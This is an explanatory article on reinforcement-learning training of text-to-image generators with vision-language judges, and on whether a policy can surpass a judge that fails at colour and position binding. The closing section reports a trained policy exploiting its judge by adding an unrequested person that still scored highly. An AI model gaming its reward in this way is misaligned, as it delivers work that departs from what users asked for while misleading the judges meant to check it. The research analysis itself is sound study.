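# Can a Judge That Fails at Compositional Reasoning Train a Model to Succeed at It?

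## What the question asks and how to test an answer

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers often finish its training with reinforcement learning, in which the generator draws pictures, a second model scores how well each picture fits its prompt, and the generator's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The generator is called the policy, and the scoring model is called the judge. The judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes in an image and text together, or a reward model, which reduces an image and its prompt to one number. Many judges make mistakes about scenes with more than one object. The question is whether this training can make a policy better at such scenes than its judge.

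A policy might draw three different images for the prompt "a red cube left of a blue sphere". The correct image shows a red cube on the left and a blue sphere on the right, the swapped image shows a blue cube on the left and a red sphere on the right, and the incomplete image shows a red cube and no sphere. To reject the incomplete image, a judge only has to detect that an object is missing. To reject the swapped image, it has to match each colour to the right shape, and judges are unreliable at this. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test with two fruits, a common image-text matching model gave one fruit the other's colour 87% of the time.

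### Binding

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, describe compositional reasoning as the ability to satisfy several constraints at once, such as counts, attributes, spatial relations and absences. They write prompts as logical formulas. For the cube and the sphere the formula is

$$\exists\, c, s:\ \text{Cube}(c) \land \text{Sphere}(s) \land \text{Red}(c) \land \text{Blue}(s) \land \text{LeftOf}(c, s)$$

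In words, there is a thing *c* and a thing *s* such that *c* is a cube, *s* is a sphere, *c* is red, *s* is blue, and *c* is left of *s*. The variables matter because the *c* that is a cube must be the same *c* that is red. Without them, only a list remains (cube, sphere, red, blue), and the swapped image satisfies all of it.

Binding is the assignment of each feature to the right object. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define it precisely using two lists. A scene's feature code lists the features that occur anywhere in it, and its object code lists the objects, each of which is a particular combination of features. The object code determines the feature code but not vice versa, because the correct and swapped images have the same colours and shapes but different objects. If a set of scenes held only these two, equally often, the feature code would leave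 exactly one bit of uncertainty about which scene it was. Huang and colleagues measure how much of this remaining uncertainty a model's internal representation removes. A model can remove none of it even if it recognises red and cubes perfectly.

Generators have the same weakness. In *UniMore*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested BAGEL, a model that both describes and draws pictures, on prompts for two coloured objects. Both objects appeared in 88.5% of its images, and both had the right colour in 53.75%. Position can be harder still. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a publicly released generator, followed prompts about spatial relations in only 16% of its images. Success also becomes less likely as a prompt adds requirements. A generator that meets each of three independent requirements 70% of the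 time would meet all three 34% of the time, and Vatsa and colleagues report that real generators do worse than this.

### The training loop

The standard method is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which researchers first used on language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to image generators. One round goes like this:

1. The policy draws a group of images for one prompt, each from different random noise. The public Flow-GRPO models used groups of 24.
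2. The judge scores every image in the group.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average. The result is the image's advantage.
4. An update makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go.
5. The changed policy draws the next group.

Step 4 raises or lowers a probability, but generators of this type don't provide one by default, because they turn a given patch of noise into a picture by a fixed sequence of steps. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at each of these steps, which makes each one a random draw with a known probability.

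The whole procedure aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R(x, c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0}\big)$$

where *c* is the prompt, *x* an image, *R* the judge's score, π the policy and π₀ the model before training. The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution of images has drifted from the starting model's, and β sets the price of drifting. When Liu and colleagues left the penalty out while training on a human-preference score, the variety of the images collapsed. If the scores in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of an image with score *r* is

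$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

(According to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which changes the size of the updates but not which images in a group gain.) Suppose a group holds just the three example images. Here is what two invented judges would do with it:

| Image | Score from a judge that ignores binding | Advantage | Score from a judge that checks binding | Advantage |
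|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.71 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| Swapped | 0.9 | +0.71 | 0.3 | −0.71 |
| Incomplete | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.3 | −0.71 |

Training with the judge that ignores binding reinforces the swapped image as strongly as the correct one. Only score differences within a group affect training, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose images all get the same score. This is a problem on hard prompts even with a perfect judge. If the policy gets a prompt right 2% of the time, 62% of its groups of 24 will contain no correct image.

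The objective also has a known optimum, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives: the best policy is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(*R*/β) and then rescaled. For two images of the same prompt this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{correct})}{\pi^*(\text{swapped})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{correct})}{\pi_0(\text{swapped})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{swapped}}}{\beta}\right)$$

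Equal scores make the last factor 1, so the starting ratio doesn't change. Suppose the untrained policy draws the correct image 30% of the time, the swapped one 30% and the incomplete one 40%, and the judge scores them 1, 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy draws them 46%, 46% and 8% of the time. Its share of correct images has risen from 30% to 46%, but it has learned nothing about which colour goes on the cube. A higher score on a compositional benchmark is therefore weak evidence of binding unless someone counts the swap errors separately.

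This calculation treats the prompt in isolation. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change what it draws for another. Zhang and Liu found strong signs of this in Flow-GRPO, which used an object detector as its judge. Before training, the generator failed all 32 tries on each of 31 spatial prompts. After training that did not include those prompts, it solved them 93% of the time.

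### Training on the judge's labels instead

People often cite evidence on this question from a different kind of experiment, weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student model trains on a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. In the cube and sphere example, the student would be trained to reproduce the judge's yes or no answers on thousands of pictures. The student would then do the same task as the judge, so both could be scored on the same test. Wherever the judge wrongly accepted a swapped image, the student would be trained on a wrong answer, and it would do better than the judge only to the extent that it failed to reproduce such errors.

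A policy in the training loop gets scores for pictures it drew itself, rather than answers to imitate. As the policy changes, the judge has to score pictures unlike the ones at the start. Success at training by imitation therefore doesn't guarantee success at training on a judge's scores.

They are related, though. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) compares fitting a language model directly to human preferences with first fitting a reward model and then training against it. It proves that both methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions, chiefly that policies and reward models can express the same set of functions. In its experiments on text summaries, however, training against a reward model worked better. The paper's explanation is that checking an answer is often a simpler function to learn than producing one.

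### Judging and generating are different abilities

That explanation has some direct support. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that models learned to check accurately whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start, even though they could not generate such routes. A judge has the easier task of checking answers that the policy it trains must generate, which is the main reason to expect that a fairly weak judge can be useful at all.

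But a model can also be better at generating than at judging, because a generator needs only one arrangement that satisfies the prompt, while a judge has to handle any picture. Zhang and Liu noticed that their trained generator drew spatial relations in a single stereotyped layout. A policy that always puts the same red cube at the left edge and the same blue sphere at the right would be correct every time, but that would be little evidence that it could grade a cluttered photograph.

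Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested the same models as generators and as judges. To use a generator as a judge, one adds noise to a picture, has the generator predict that noise under each of several captions, and picks the caption with the smallest error. Three people judged that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium put two requested colours on the right objects in 252 of 400 images, compared with 18 of 400 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yet as a judge on existing benchmarks, the newer model picked the right caption 39% of the time, against 43% for its predecessors. The scoring method explained part of this low accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues reweighted the noise levels using a small share of the test data, the newer model's accuracy on one binding test rose from 63% to 98%.

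Models built for both understanding and generation show the same split. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. BAGEL did better in words on world knowledge (88% against 59%) and better in pictures on following editing instructions (76% against 59%). Fine-tuning one ability often had little effect on the other. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) reports that RecA, an earlier training method, markedly improved models' image generation but not their understanding.

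### Three senses of exceeding the judge

Since the two abilities come apart, "the policy exceeds its judge" can mean at least three things.

1. In the judging sense, the trained model is the more accurate of the two when someone asks both to judge the same pictures.
2. In the selection sense, one picture from the trained policy is right more often than the judge's best-of-N pick. Best-of-N means drawing N pictures from the untrained policy and keeping the one that the judge scores highest.
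3. In the blind-spot sense, the trained policy is right on compositions where the judge is at chance, that is, where it accepts wrong pictures as often as right ones (Youden's J, the difference between the two rates, is then zero).

Testing the selection sense means comparing the trained model with best-of-N, which uses the same judge without training, to see what training adds beyond the judge itself. The blind-spot sense needs a baseline too, because if the untrained policy already drew the red cube and blue sphere correctly, the training loop did not cause its later success.

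The answers can differ for the same policy. Suppose a policy again starts at 30% correct, 30% swapped and 40% incomplete images, and its judge accepts 90% of correct images, 60% of swapped ones and no incomplete ones. Suppose also that the judge's errors are random within each type of image. Best-of-16 then keeps a random image from those the judge accepted, and that image is correct 60% of the time. Training instead uses the average scores, which are 0.9 for correct images and 0.6 for swapped ones, and with β at 0.1 the optimal policy is correct 95% of the time. This policy exceeds the judge in the selection sense. It doesn't in the blind-spot sense, because the judge was never at chance. Whether it does in the judging sense is unknown, because the training included no practice at judging.

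Now suppose that the judge cannot separate correct from swapped images of cubes and spheres but makes no mistakes on nine other prompts, about animals and fruit. The policy learns binding from those nine, applies it to the cube and sphere, and draws each of the ten prompts correctly 85% of the time. It has then exceeded its judge in the blind-spot sense on the cube and sphere, where best-of-16 gets 50%. But if best-of-16 gets 99% on the other nine prompts, it averages 94% over the whole set, so the policy has not exceeded its judge in the selection sense. A student trained only on the judge's labels could exceed the judge in the judging sense without drawing anything.

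Two studies show what measuring the selection sense involves. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) computes an exchange rate, the smallest N at which best-of-N from the untrained generator matches one picture from the trained one. The study used the public Flow-GRPO model and 398 new prompts in the style of GenEval, a benchmark of short compositional prompts scored by an object detector. On prompts that don't mention position, best-of-16 chosen by a vision-language model was about as good as one trained picture. On prompts that do, a person who looked through 8 untrained pictures found a correct one for 52% of the prompts, while a single trained picture was correct for 92%. However, the model that chose the pictures was not the detector that had trained the policy, so the study measures how many samples training is worth but doesn't quite test the selection sense. Zhang and Liu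 did use the same detector for training and selection, but it also graded the results. On spatial prompts, a single trained picture passed 94% of the time, while even 128 untrained pictures included one that passed for only 89% of prompts.

The result depends a good deal on who grades. Bhatnagar had people compare best-of-16 with one picture from the trained model over all his prompts, and they put the trained model 5.5 points ahead. The lead was almost twice as large when a detector graded the same pictures, and there was none when a vision-language model did. For the cube and the sphere, if the grader shares the judge's weakness, every swapped image that both accept will wrongly count as a success.

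## How vision-language judges fail at composition

Some kinds of vision-language judge fail at composition, while others fail much less. A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns the picture and the caption into separate lists of numbers and scores the pair by how similar the lists are. A generative vision-language model reads the picture and caption together and answers in words. To use it as a judge, a developer can ask "Is this a good image of a red cube and a blue sphere?" and take the probability of "Yes" as the score. A preference reward model is one of these two kinds of model, trained further on pairs of pictures that people have ranked.

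### The bag-of-words finding

The problem has been known since 2022, when Tristan Thrush and colleagues published Winoground, a set of 400 items that each contain two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order. The model has to match each caption to its picture. *BEiTScore* (2026), which proposes a newer caption scorer, notes that many earlier encoders struggled to beat chance on Winoground. Also in 2022, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the failure its usual name when they described these models as treating a caption like a bag of words, which means they attend to which words occur but largely ignore their arrangement. A pure bag-of-words model could not distinguish "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere".

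Later benchmarks addressed flaws in earlier ones. Some early benchmarks generated their wrong captions mechanically, and these read so badly that a language model could pick the right caption without seeing the picture. SugarCrepe (2023) used fluent wrong captions. Winoground had a different flaw. Its pictures came from searches of a photo library, so the two pictures in an item can differ in setting and layout as well as in composition. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) found that about 97% of pixels differ between the paired pictures in Winoground and similar benchmarks. It introduced 1,776 pairs in which a single edit separates the two pictures and 8% of pixels change on average.

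Their most useful comparison is between two kinds of edit to the same scenes. One gives an object a new colour, which a model can detect without binding colours to objects. The other swaps the colours of two objects. A model passes an item only if it matches each caption to the right picture and each picture to the right caption, which random scores would achieve one time in six. Across 22 contrastive-type models, pass rates ranged from 17% to 52% for new colours. For swapped colours, all but one model passed 5.8% of items or fewer.

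A fixed preference for one caption could explain scores this far below chance. If a model gives one of the two captions a slightly higher score whatever the picture, it will get one picture right and the other wrong every time, and it will never pass. One CLIP model showed signs of such a preference on an older test of spatial words, choosing "on" correctly 92% of the time and "under" 22%. Delisle and Perona conclude that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but the scores show only that binding is missing. The one exception, DreamLIP, passed 18.6% of the exchanged-colour items. Its developers had trained it on long, detailed captions, so richer training text may help a little.

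### From one object to three

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tests how the failure grows with the number of objects. It generates pictures of household objects from templates, then uses a detector to check that the objects are there and a vision-language model to check their colours. These automatic checks agreed with human reviewers at least 94% of the time.

Contrastive models did fairly well with one object. On white backgrounds, they picked the right colour out of 20 in 65–92% of cases and the right object out of 250 in 81–98%. In tests with more objects, the wrong captions rearranged the right one. A harder "confusion" test added captions that repeat a colour or an object, such as "a red cube and a red sphere". The table gives results on white backgrounds.

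| Test | Chance | Best of 20 standard contrastive models | Three generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, colours swapped | 50% | 74% | 88–90% |
| Three objects, colours rearranged | 17% | 19% | 82–90% |
| Three objects, confusion test | 0.1% | 12% | 32–40% |
| Two objects, positions swapped | 50% | 59% | 79–83% |
| Three objects, positions rearranged | 17% | 24% | 41–55% |
| Three geometric solids, colours rearranged | 17% | 36% | 37–48% |

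With three household objects, the standard contrastive models score close to chance on colours. TripletCLIP, a contrastive model trained on swapped captions, does only a little better. It scores 23% on those colours, and on positions it scores 65% with two objects and 30% with three. The generative models (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B, all fairly small and freely available) handle colour swaps well but are weaker on positions among three objects and on the confusion test. Part of the drop on the confusion test comes from the number of wrong captions a model has to reject, which is over 700 for each three-object picture. People got about 96% right, but they chose among at most 50 captions.

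The last row is strange because the same generative models that assign colours correctly to three household objects mostly fail with three geometric solids, such as cubes and pyramids, although they still get 79% to 85% with two. Sbrolli and colleagues offer no explanation specific to this. For this kind of judge, two coloured shapes are therefore a very different task from three.

Realistic backgrounds helped contrastive models with positions, by up to 17 points on matched scenes, but hurt them with colours, probably because the background adds colours of its own. The pictures came from a generator that often failed. Only about 3% of the attempted white-background pictures with three coloured objects passed the checks, so all these figures are limited to scenes that the generator could draw.

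### How much of the failure is binding

A judge that rejects "a red cube and a blue sphere" might be failing to bind each colour to its object, or just failing to see the sphere. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures to combine facts from failures to recognise each one. They took captions such as "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling." and made wrong versions by replacing one item at a time, for example "sofa" with "chair". Then they broke each caption into single statements ("There is a sofa in the image") and made the same replacements there. A model passed the broken-up version only if it got every statement right. They used the difference between the two pass rates to measure how much worse models do when they have to combine the facts.

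For captions with objects, attributes and relations, six of the seven models did between 0.8 and 5.3 percentage points worse on the combined caption. The seventh, CE-CLIP, which was trained against hard wrong captions, did 5.7 points better. For captions with only objects and attributes, the range was much wider, from 12.7 points worse to 20.3 points better.

Gandhi and colleagues then fitted a linear model of accuracy on each skill:

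$$\text{accuracy}_t = \alpha + \beta_O\, n_O + \beta_A\, n_A + \beta_R\, n_R$$

Here *t* is the skill under test, and the *n* terms count the objects, attributes and relations in the caption. Accuracy on each skill fell mainly when the caption had more items of that skill's own type. Each additional attribute lowered attribute accuracy by 2.4 to 4.1 points in every model, while additional items of other types mostly did little harm or even helped. Training against hard wrong captions did not remove this effect.

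They conclude from this that joint reasoning explains only part of compositional failure. That is right for the errors they tested, but these didn't include swaps. Each replacement had to be something absent from the scene's annotations, so a bag-of-words model could in principle reject every wrong caption because it mentions, for example, a chair or the colour white when the scene has neither. The study shows that recognition itself gets worse as scenes get more crowded. It can't show that binding is a minor problem, and the gap between new and exchanged colours in CompoSET suggests that binding is a major problem for contrastive models.

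Generative models are also better at judging whether an object is present than at catching other errors. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, scored 82% to 87% on object presence but near chance on two other types of error.

### How the strongest models do

Larger commercial models are better but still unreliable. On 200 CompoSET items, Delisle and Perona found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, against 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models answered four separate two-way questions per item, so guessing would pass about 6% of items rather than 17%. If the four answers were independent, 42.5% would correspond to about 81% accuracy on each. The order of the options also mattered. When asked which of two pictures fits a caption, Gemini Flash was right 76.5%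 of the time if the correct picture came first and 30% if it came second. Delisle and Perona averaged over both orders, and anyone using such a model to compare pictures would need to do the same.

Crowded scenes are harder still. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) asked models about one object surrounded by, on average, 48 similar ones. On real photographs, GPT-5 answered 52.8% of the attribute questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%. People got 89.3%, and always giving the most common answer would get 34.3%. Marking the object in the picture raised accuracy by about 15 points on average, so much of the difficulty lies in finding it. Models also made more mistakes on finer properties than on coarse ones. Across models, 26% of answers about a pillow's type were wrong, compared with 78% of answers about its colour.

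On average, the models overcounted by about one object when there were none and undercounted by between nine and ten when there were 14. The best model scored 56.7% on a measure that gives credit for near misses, while people scored 87.7%.

Visual skills have improved quickly but unevenly. On the abstract puzzles in *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.3%, while non-frontier models averaged 26.8%. These puzzles don't test binding, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead suggests that a developer at the end of 2026 could find a better judge than the scores above imply. Even a 7-billion-parameter model gets about nine in ten colour swaps right in a clean scene with two objects.

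### What preference training does to a judge

Developers often adapt such a model so that it also predicts which pictures people like. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects compositional skill. The judge scores one picture against a correct and an incorrect caption, and it passes if the correct caption scores higher, so chance is 50%. If the test used two different pictures, the judge might choose the prettier one, and the result would reveal little about its compositional skill.

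| Judge | Winoground | Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 71.9% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 83.9% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 72.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 66.8% |
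| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 56.6% |

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are preference reward models built on older text-and-image encoders such as CLIP. Like CLIP itself, they score near chance on Winoground and on tests of spatial position. They lack compositional skill because the encoders they were built on lacked it too. However, ImageReward scores 83.9% on swapped attributes, so whether a judge is near chance depends on the benchmark, even for a single type of error.

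HPSv3 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on about 1.3 million ranked pairs. This training raised its agreement with human preferences by 10 points but lowered its accuracy by 17 points on Winoground, 24 on swapped attributes, 11 on position and 8 on counting. It also made the model worse at a task that doesn't require binding, detecting an invented object or attribute in a caption. HPSv3 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 98% for the original model and 90% for CLIP. Counting is the only skill in the table at which the original model was not very good either.

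Su and colleagues reproduced the loss under controlled conditions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on about 120,000 ranked pairs, and its average over the whole set of visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. A model from another family, SmolVLM2, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. They then tried three standard ways of protecting old skills during new training:

- Changing less of the model. They used low-rank updates (LoRA), which restrict how far the weights can move, or trained only the last four layers. This saved a little visual skill, lost some preference accuracy and came nowhere near the original model.
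- Averaging the weights of the trained and the original model. Visual skill ended up below what a straight line between the two models would give, and preference accuracy was highest with no averaging at all.
- Calibration. Instead of adding a new output layer that produces a score, they trained the model's own probability of answering "Yes". This kept most of the visual skill but fitted human preferences about 2 points worse.

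Su and colleagues describe the skill as forgotten, but some of it may remain in the network without affecting the score. The usual method adds a new output layer that starts from random values. Judges saved early in training did worse on the visual tests than judges saved later, which fits better with the new layer still learning to use the skill than with training gradually erasing it. Calibration, which kept the model's old way of answering, also kept most of the skill. Whether the skill is lost or unused makes no difference to a policy in training, which gets only the score. It does matter for repairing the judge, since recovering a skill that is still present should take less data than teaching it again.

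### CrossPairs

The repair that worked was a change to the training data. Ordinary preference data pairs two pictures under one prompt. Su and colleagues added CrossPairs, which pair a correct and an incorrect prompt for one picture, as in their test. To see why this helps, split the judge's score for picture *x* and prompt *c* into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c), \qquad a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'}\big[r(x,c')\big]$$

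The first part, *a*, is the picture's average score over all prompts. It captures whatever the judge rewards regardless of the prompt, such as sharpness or attractive lighting. The remainder, *m*, depends on how picture and prompt fit together. Reward models usually learn by minimising −log σ(*r* of the winner − *r* of the loser), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in scores matters, and for an ordinary pair, with preferred picture *x*₁ and rejected picture *x*₂, it is

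$$r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c) = \big[a(x_1) - a(x_2)\big] + \big[m(x_1,c) - m(x_2,c)\big]$$

The judge can make this difference large by learning only about looks. For a CrossPair, with correct prompt *c*₁ and incorrect prompt *c*₂, the difference is

$$r(x,c_1) - r(x,c_2) = \big[a(x) + m(x,c_1)\big] - \big[a(x) + m(x,c_2)\big] = m(x,c_1) - m(x,c_2)$$

The term for looks is the same on both sides and cancels, so the judge can reduce its error only through *m* or by learning which prompts are more plausible. It could do the latter without looking at the picture, because any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone does not cancel. This could work when "a cup on a table" is reversed, because a table on a cup is implausible, but not when a cube and a sphere swap colours.

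The CrossPairs came from existing datasets and made up 24% of the training mix. They consisted of rendered shapes with their attributes swapped, photographs with a spatial relation reversed, counts changed by one, and pictures such as "a black mug with red liquid" with the colours exchanged. The table compares three versions of Qwen3-2B.

| Test | Original model | Preference data only | With CrossPairs |
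|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | 93.4% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Position (WhatsUp) | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| Spatial relations (CVBench) | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| Counting (CVBench) | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| Agreement with human preferences | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

The average over all the visual tests returned to 85.3%, almost exactly where it started, with no loss of preference accuracy. On individual tests, counting scores ended well above the original model's, the Winoground score recovered only about half its loss, and the score on one of the two spatial tests got worse. The pairing itself seems to help, because the average reached only 82.2% when Su and colleagues used the same added data as ordinary question-answering exercises.

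The same algebra shows a limit of the fixed-picture test. In the training loop the prompt is fixed and the pictures differ, so *a* does not cancel. Suppose a judge scores the correct picture of the cube and sphere half a point higher for fit, but the swapped picture a whole point higher for sharpness. It passes the fixed-picture test, yet in training it gives the swapped picture the higher reward. Su and colleagues also ran a test closer to the training loop, using pairs of generated pictures in which people had marked the one that better fits the prompt. The judge trained with CrossPairs agreed with people's choices 68.0% of the time, against 62.4% without it. On attributes the figures were 66.4% and 62.0%. This test has different pictures and errors, so differences in looks may not explain the whole gap between 68% and 85%, but a judge is still likely to be less accurate in training than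 its fixed-picture score suggests.

### Selecting and training with the repaired judge

Su and colleagues first used the judges for best-of-N selection on GenEval. With SD-Turbo, a fast generator, the repaired judge's picks were correct 55.4% of the time with 4 candidates and 64.5% with 50. HPSv3's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 62.4%. With FLUX.1-Schnell, a stronger generator, the repaired judge's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.1%. With 50 candidates, the repaired judge scored about 4 points above the average of the seven other judges on each generator, and a little over 2 points above the best of them. With 4 candidates, its lead was too small to distinguish from noise.

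On FLUX.1-Schnell with 50 candidates, CLIP was the best of those other judges at 75.7%, just ahead of HPSv3 at 75.5%. The two were about equally good at selection even though CLIP was near chance on Winoground and HPSv3 scored 11 points higher there. This is probably because many GenEval failures are missing objects, which CLIP can detect.

The reinforcement learning experiments used DiffusionNFT, another method that scores groups of pictures, with prompts written by ordinary users. The repair mattered far more here. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with the repaired judge reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds. When it was trained with the judge that had learned from preference data alone, its score fell from about 46% at round 10 to about 39% at round 50. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56% with the repaired judge and did not improve with the other. Yet the two judges matched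 human preferences equally often, and the unrepaired one was only slightly worse in best-of-N selection. Training can keep moving the generator towards whatever the judge overrates, while selection only chooses among pictures the untrained generator already produces.

The unrepaired judge scored 84% on swapped attributes, yet training on it still made composition worse. So a judge's skill in a test doesn't guarantee that a policy will benefit from it. The size of the gain from the repaired judge is harder to interpret, because Su and colleagues ran the generator with few drawing steps and without the usual technique for strengthening the prompt's influence. This made its initial pictures poor, and some of the improvement may be recovery from that. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, the generator trained with the repaired judge had its clearest lead on spatial relations and counting. On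 colours, where binding matters most, it did about as well as generators trained with the strongest of the other judges.

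## The view that the judge limits the policy

The two judges that Su and colleagues compared agreed with people equally often, but only the one with better compositional skill improved the generator. Results like this support the view that a policy can't learn a distinction that its judge doesn't make. The argument has four steps:

1. During training, a policy learns about its pictures only through the judge's scores. If two pictures of a prompt get the same score, the update treats them alike.
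2. A judge that ignores binding gives the correct and the swapped picture the same score.
3. Training on this judge therefore gives the policy no reason to prefer the correct picture.
4. Training does make the policy draw more of whatever scores highest, including wrong pictures that the judge overrates.

The known optimum of the training objective makes this exact. If the judge always gives the same picture the same score, pictures with equal scores keep their starting proportions. Among the pictures with any given score *s*, the share of correct ones is the same after training as before:

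$$\pi^*(\text{correct} \mid R = s) = \pi_0(\text{correct} \mid R = s)$$

The trained policy's accuracy is an average of these shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

$$\pi^*(\text{correct}) \le \max_s\ \pi_0(\text{correct} \mid R = s)$$

For the policy that starts at 30% correct, 30% swapped and 40% incomplete pictures, half of the pictures that a swap-blind judge rates highest are correct, so no amount of training on that prompt can take the policy above 50%. Best-of-N with the same judge has the same limit. (If the judge's errors vary at random, averaging over many pictures can cancel some of them, and the limit no longer holds in this form.)

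### Better judges and better policies

If the judge limits the policy, better judges should give better policies. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares four judges by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each one and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. Its training method, CompGen, generates prompts from scene graphs, which list objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A language model turns each graph into a prompt, and a program turns the same graph into yes-or-no questions about each object, count, attribute and relation. The reward is the judge's average probability of "yes".

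| Judge | GenEval | TIFA | T2I-CompBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 42.1% | 78.7% | 29.9% | 54.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 42.0% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 57.2% |
| CLIP-FlanT5-XXL | 45.1% | 81.4% | 31.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.2% | 84.8% | 37.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 53.9% | 85.7% | 37.7% | 66.6% |

Wang, Fu and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation between the judge's ability and the result, but they didn't measure the judges' ability separately. LLaVA-1.6 is the newer version of LLaVA-1.5, so those two are probably in the right order, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. The InstructBLIP row is also odd, because that policy got the best T2I-CompBench score of all even though its GenEval score didn't change and its TIFA score fell. Part of the T2I-CompBench score comes from BLIP-VQA, a relative of InstructBLIP, so the policy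 may have learned to draw pictures that this family of models scores highly.

*PromptEcho* (2026) scores a picture by how well a vision-language model can predict the prompt's words from it, and similarly reports that larger vision-language models gave better rewards.

Better judges train better policies, but this doesn't show that the judge limits the policy, because the same ranking would appear if every policy ended up somewhat better than its judge. Testing for a limit would require comparing how often each judge accepts swapped pictures with how often its policy draws them.

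CompGen's results also suggest that something besides the judge limited Stable Diffusion 1.5. With LLaVA-1.6 as the judge, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached only 54% on GenEval, while a second generator, SimpleAR, rose from 53% to 63%. The question format also mattered, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 66.6% on the five benchmarks when LLaVA-1.6 answered separate questions about each picture, but 61.4% when it gave one overall answer.

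Nor is accuracy the only thing that makes a judge a good teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied language models and proved that training is slow when the judge's scores barely separate the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. If *V* is the variance of the scores under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

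$$V^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. A perfectly accurate judge can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one whose scores are further apart. The same judge can also work well for one policy and poorly for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a substitute judge could work better than training on the true reward. These results are about speed, so a slow judge might still succeed eventually, but real training runs stop after a fixed budget.

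CompGen divides the scores in each group by their spread, which corrects for scores that are close together. It doesn't correct for a judge that scores pictures with missing objects far below the correct one but swapped pictures only slightly below it. The policy could learn little about binding from such a judge, even if the judge ranked every swapped picture below the correct one.

### What policies exploit

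There is good evidence that training favours whatever the judge overrates. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A policy trained with HPSv3 as the judge added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

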